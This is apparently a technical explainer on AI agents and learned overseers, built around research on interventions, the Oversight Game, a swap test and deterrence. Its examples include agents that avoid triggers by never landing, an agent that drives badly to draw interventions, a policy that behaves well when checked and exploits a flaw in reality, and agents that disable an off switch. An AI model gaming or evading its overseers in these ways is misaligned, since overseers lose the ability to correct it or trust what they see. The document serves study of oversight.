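- *Overseer withdrawal*: the overseer intervenes less in response to the same behaviour.

In degenerate suppression, the overseer gains by intervening less, and its remaining interventions add nothing. Only overseer withdrawal can be degenerate suppression, but withdrawal can also be selective intervention or justified restraint.

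When the agent is learning too, the intervention rate and the score are not enough to show why interventions fell. The calendar agent completes 70% of its tasks alone and 62% with the reference overseer. Suppose engineers train both for another month, and the intervention rate falls from 40% to 5% while the success rate rises to 70%. The agent may have improved enough to complete 72% alone, with the remaining interventions lowering that by 2 points. It may instead have learned to write confident notes that lower the monitor's estimate of the risk without improving the bookings. Or the monitor may have stopped responding to signs of trouble. When interventions do harm on average, any change to the agent or the overseer that prevents them can raise the score.

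### A lander that stays off the ground

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* gives a clear example of trigger avoidance. The agent has to land a simulated spacecraft, and a fixed overseer ends the attempt with an emergency stop if the craft descends too fast near the ground. The researchers compared two training methods. RLIF gives the agent a reward of −1 for each intervention and 0 otherwise. RIFT uses the same reward but also keeps the agent close to a policy it learned earlier by imitating an expert.

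Both methods taught the agent to avoid interventions, RIFT by landing safely and RLIF by staying away from the ground.

An emergency stop tells the agent that something is wrong but not what to do instead. How much the agent can learn from it depends on how many policies avoid interventions equally well. If the overseer intervenes at every departure from the best action, only the best policy avoids interventions, so avoiding them means doing the task well. If it objects only to one bad action in one state, a great many policies avoid interventions, including useless ones. RLIF has no information about the task that would help it choose among them. RIFT minimises

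intervention rate + ω × distance from the earlier policy

where ω is a small weight, 0.001 in the landing task. Among the policies that avoid interventions, it therefore favours those that resemble the earlier policy.

Even a strict overseer can teach an agent little if it reacts late. In another version of the task, the overseer intervened whenever an action was clearly worse than the best one available. The RLIF agent succeeded in 62% of attempts when the overseer intervened immediately but in only 1% when it intervened 32 steps later, probably because the agent could not tell which action had caused the intervention. The RIFT agent succeeded in 99% of attempts in both cases.

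RIFT depends on an earlier policy that contains information about the task. When the researchers used a policy they had trained only to avoid interventions, which succeeded nearly half the time, RIFT left the success rate almost unchanged.

An intervention that ends the task can also carry a hidden penalty. Suppose the agent's expected reward from the next state onwards is 10, and the learning algorithm discounts future reward by 1% per step. If the algorithm treats an emergency stop as the true end of the task, it values the next state at 0. The stop then lowers the agent's estimated return by 9.9, even if the designer has set the penalty for interventions to zero.

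The researchers tested this by setting the penalty to zero. The agent still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. To fix this, they end the attempt but still count the estimated value of the state that followed, so that the agent receives only the penalty the designer chose.

The study also measured the intervention rate with the overseer present and, separately, the success rate without it. By intervention rate alone, the craft that never landed would have seemed as good as the one that did.

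### Agents that seek, avoid or ignore interventions

An agent can also learn to cause interventions. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a guardian for a simulated car, with an expert driving policy that takes over whenever the agent's action differs too much from its own. Without a limit on interventions, the agent can learn to drive dangerously so that the guardian takes over all the time. It then earns a high reward under supervision but cannot finish a drive alone.

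To prevent this, Peng and colleagues trained the agent to maximise

reward − λ × (interventions − C)

where C is the number of interventions allowed per drive and λ is a penalty that training adjusts to keep the agent within this limit. The charge for intervening in the earlier threshold formula applies to the overseer, but this one applies to the agent. It pushes the intervention rate down directly, so a falling rate is not in itself evidence of better driving. However, the guardian makes trigger avoidance difficult, because it compares every action with what the expert would do.

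An agent's response to interventions also depends on how it learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, compared four learning algorithms:

- Q-learning values an action as if the agent could always take the best action afterwards, even where an overseer would replace it.
- Virtual Sarsa assumes that the agent's own next choice will take effect, even where an overseer would replace it.
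- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that actually takes effect, so it learns which states lead to interventions. But it values the current action as if no one would replace it.
- Evolution strategies try out complete policies and favour those that earn the most reward, including the effects of any interventions.

In one experiment, the agent chose between a simulated task and a real one, and a random event reversed its choice 10% of the time. The reward had an exploitable flaw. Completing the task earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earned 1 and 3. Before the agent acted in reality, a supervisor checked what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, which gave a reward of −3.

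The table shows what each algorithm learned in all 100 training runs, with the honest policy for comparison. The last two columns follow from the rules of the experiment.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Intervention rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 90% | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 90% | −2.6 |
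| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 10% | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes | Exploits | 0% | 2.7 |
| Honest policy | Real | Completes | Completes | 0% | 1.8 |

The supervisor follows the same rule throughout, so every difference in the intervention rate comes from the agent. Empirical Sarsa avoids the supervisor by choosing the simulated task. Evolution strategies find a policy that behaves well when the supervisor checks it but exploits the flaw in reality. That policy has the same intervention rate as the honest one but a higher score.

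Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable here despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. But an agent that ignores changes to its actions can also ignore damage to itself. In one further test, the agent could disable its off switch, and in another it could drink whisky that made its later movements unreliable. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

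The environments were small, and the researchers did not test the policy-gradient methods commonly used to train language models. They mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions. Trigger avoidance is therefore a risk with learned overseers too.

### An agent and an overseer that learn together

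Overman and Bayati (2025) found in *The Oversight Game* that an agent and an overseer that both learn need not stop intervening altogether, even when each intervention lowers their reward. At each step, the agent either acts alone or asks for oversight, while the overseer either trusts it or oversees the step. The overseer can change what happens only if the agent asks and the overseer oversees. Both receive the same reward, which subtracts 3 for asking, 3 for overseeing and a much larger amount for a safety violation.

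The researchers built 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses software tools. In one, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock, and the assistant has to work out which emails count as invitations. If the assistant acts alone at that point, it has an 80% chance of committing a violation, which carries a penalty of 40. With oversight, it avoids the violation.

Two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters played the agent and the overseer. Each learned separately from the shared reward. The table shows the results of ten training runs.

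| | Early in training | After training, average | Range over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asks at risky states | about 85% | 99.4% | 97.9% to 100% |
| Overseer oversees at risky states | about 85% | 99.8% | 98% to 100% |
| Agent asks at safe states | 40% to 50% | 3.9% | 0% to 19.3% |
| Overseer oversees at safe states | 40% to 50% | 2.7% | 0% to 7% |

Assuming two states in ten are risky, about the average in these scenarios, the overall rate of overseeing fell from roughly 53% to 22%. The drop came entirely from safe states, while overseeing became more common at risky ones. An evaluator who saw only the overall rate might mistake the drop for suppression.

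The experiment is therefore evidence that penalizing a learned overseer for intervening doesn't always make it stop. Whether oversight continues depends on several conditions, starting with the size of the penalty for violations. At the smart lock, acting alone incurs an average penalty of 32 (80% of 40), while asking and overseeing together incur a penalty of 6. Oversight also sometimes halts a task that might have succeeded, but the added loss is too small to reverse the comparison.

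The starting point also matters. The table shows the expected cost of each combination at the smart lock, excluding tasks that oversight halts.

| | Overseer trusts | Overseer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts alone** | 32 | 35 |
| **Agent asks** | 35 | 6 |

Asking and overseeing together gives by far the lowest loss. But if the agent never asks, the overseer lowers its loss by 3 by trusting it, and if the overseer never oversees, the agent lowers its loss by 3 by not asking. Never asking and never overseeing is therefore a stable combination, since neither learner can do better by changing alone. Overman and Bayati rely on a theorem that learners in this kind of game converge to a stable combination, but the theorem does not determine which one.

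If the overseer oversees with probability x, asking prevents an average loss of 32x for the agent but subtracts 3 from its score, so asking helps only when x is above about 9%. The models started far above that level, probably because their instructions told them to ask or oversee when an action seemed risky. If the agent had started out never asking and the overseer never overseeing, exploration might not have changed that. In training, 10% of actions were random, and half of the overseer's random actions would be "oversee", so the agent would have met an overseeing partner only about 5% of the time.

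Other features of the experiment also favoured oversight:

- The agent learned only when to ask. The rest of its behaviour was fixed, so it could not learn to make a risky action look safe.
- The agent and the overseer had the same reward, so neither could gain at the other's expense. In a simpler test with unequal charges, they still learned to avoid all violations.
- A language model played the human overseer, and real people may respond differently.
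- The results cover "all 10 successful training runs", which leaves open whether other runs failed.

The simpler test used a grid with lava on the agent's usual route. The overseer could replace a dangerous step only with a random safe one. When asking and overseeing carried equal penalties, the rates of both fell from about 50% to 28.2%, while the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero. Random corrections were enough because they only had to avoid the lava.

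### The swap test

To find out whether the agent or the overseer is responsible for a falling intervention rate, engineers can save old and new versions of both and run all four pairings on the same tasks. They have to freeze every version during the test so that none of them adapts to its new partner. Suppose the intervention rates are:

| | Old overseer | New overseer |
|---|---|---|
| **Old agent** | 40% | 5% |
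| **New agent** | 38% | 4% |

The rate fell by 36 points in total. Replacing only the overseer lowers it by 35 points with the old agent and 34 with the new one. Replacing only the agent lowers it by 2 points with the old overseer and 1 with the new one. Nearly all of the fall therefore comes from the change in the overseer.

These rates rule out the agent as the main cause, but they do not show whether the overseer got better. To tell, the engineers also need success rates, including those of each agent working alone. The table gives two possible sets of results, both consistent with the intervention rates above.

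| | Alone | Old overseer | New overseer, case 1 | New overseer, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old agent** | 70% | 62% | 70% | 74% |
| **New agent** | 71% | 63% | 71% | 75% |

In case 1, success rises from 62% with the old pair to 71% with the new pair. Of those 9 points, 8 come from removing the old overseer's harm and 1 comes from a better agent. The new overseer adds nothing to what either agent achieves alone, so this is degenerate suppression. In case 2, success rises by 13 points, and the 4 points beyond the gain in case 1 come from useful interventions.

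The results would point to the agent instead if the new agent lowered the intervention rate from 40% to 6% with the old overseer, while the new overseer made little difference to either agent. The engineers would then need to know whether the agent had improved or only learned to avoid triggers. They should run both agents without an overseer and count failures and harms with a measure that does not depend on it. The new agent will have fewer than the old one if it has improved, but about as many or more if it only avoids triggers, like the lander that stopped crashing but never landed.

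The intervention rate may also fall only when the new agent is paired with the new overseer. The two may have learned to cooperate, as in the Oversight Game, or the agent may have found a weakness that only the new overseer has. The engineers should then examine the cases where the old overseer would have intervened on the new agent but the new overseer did not.

### When a quiet overseer changes the agent

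An overseer can prevent harm without intervening if the agent has learned that harmful actions would trigger an intervention. This deterrence makes a low intervention rate hard to interpret.

Suppose the calendar agent's reward rises by 1 when it pays a deposit without approval, because that gets the booking done faster, and falls by 4 when the overseer blocks such a payment. If the overseer blocks a share b of these payments, each attempt earns on average

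(1 − b) × 1 − b × 4 = 1 − 5b

The agent gains from attempting unapproved payments only if the overseer blocks fewer than 20% of them. If the overseer blocks 80%, the agent loses an average of 3 per attempt, so an agent that learns from the consequences will stop attempting them.

The overseer then has almost no unapproved payments left to block, and most of its remaining interventions are false alarms. If its training continues, it can raise its score by blocking less. Once b falls below 20%, unapproved payments become profitable for the agent again. If the agent is still learning and occasionally tries one, the payments will return.

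A swap test could miss the overseer's deterrent effect. The frozen agent has learned to ask for approval, and it may keep asking when engineers pair it with a silent overseer. The comparison with the null policy would then suggest that the overseer is unnecessary, although the agent's good behaviour depends on it. To measure deterrence, engineers can continue training two copies of the agent in a simulator, one with the active overseer and one with the quiet one. They can then compare how often each copy attempts the harmful action.

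The loss can appear sooner with other agents. A Q-learning agent ignores interventions, so they don't deter it from attempting the payments, and a swap test will reveal the harm as soon as a quiet overseer lets them through. An agent that has come to rely on a guardian will also do badly immediately. A language-model agent might notice mid-task that no one is blocking its actions and change its behaviour without further training.

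Deterrence matters only if the agent stands to gain from the harmful action. If the agent's own reward penalises unapproved payments enough, it has no reason to return to them when the overseer stops intervening. If engineers cannot be sure the penalty is large enough, a fixed block on the most harmful actions, like the one suggested earlier for live trials, will also keep deterring the agent from them.
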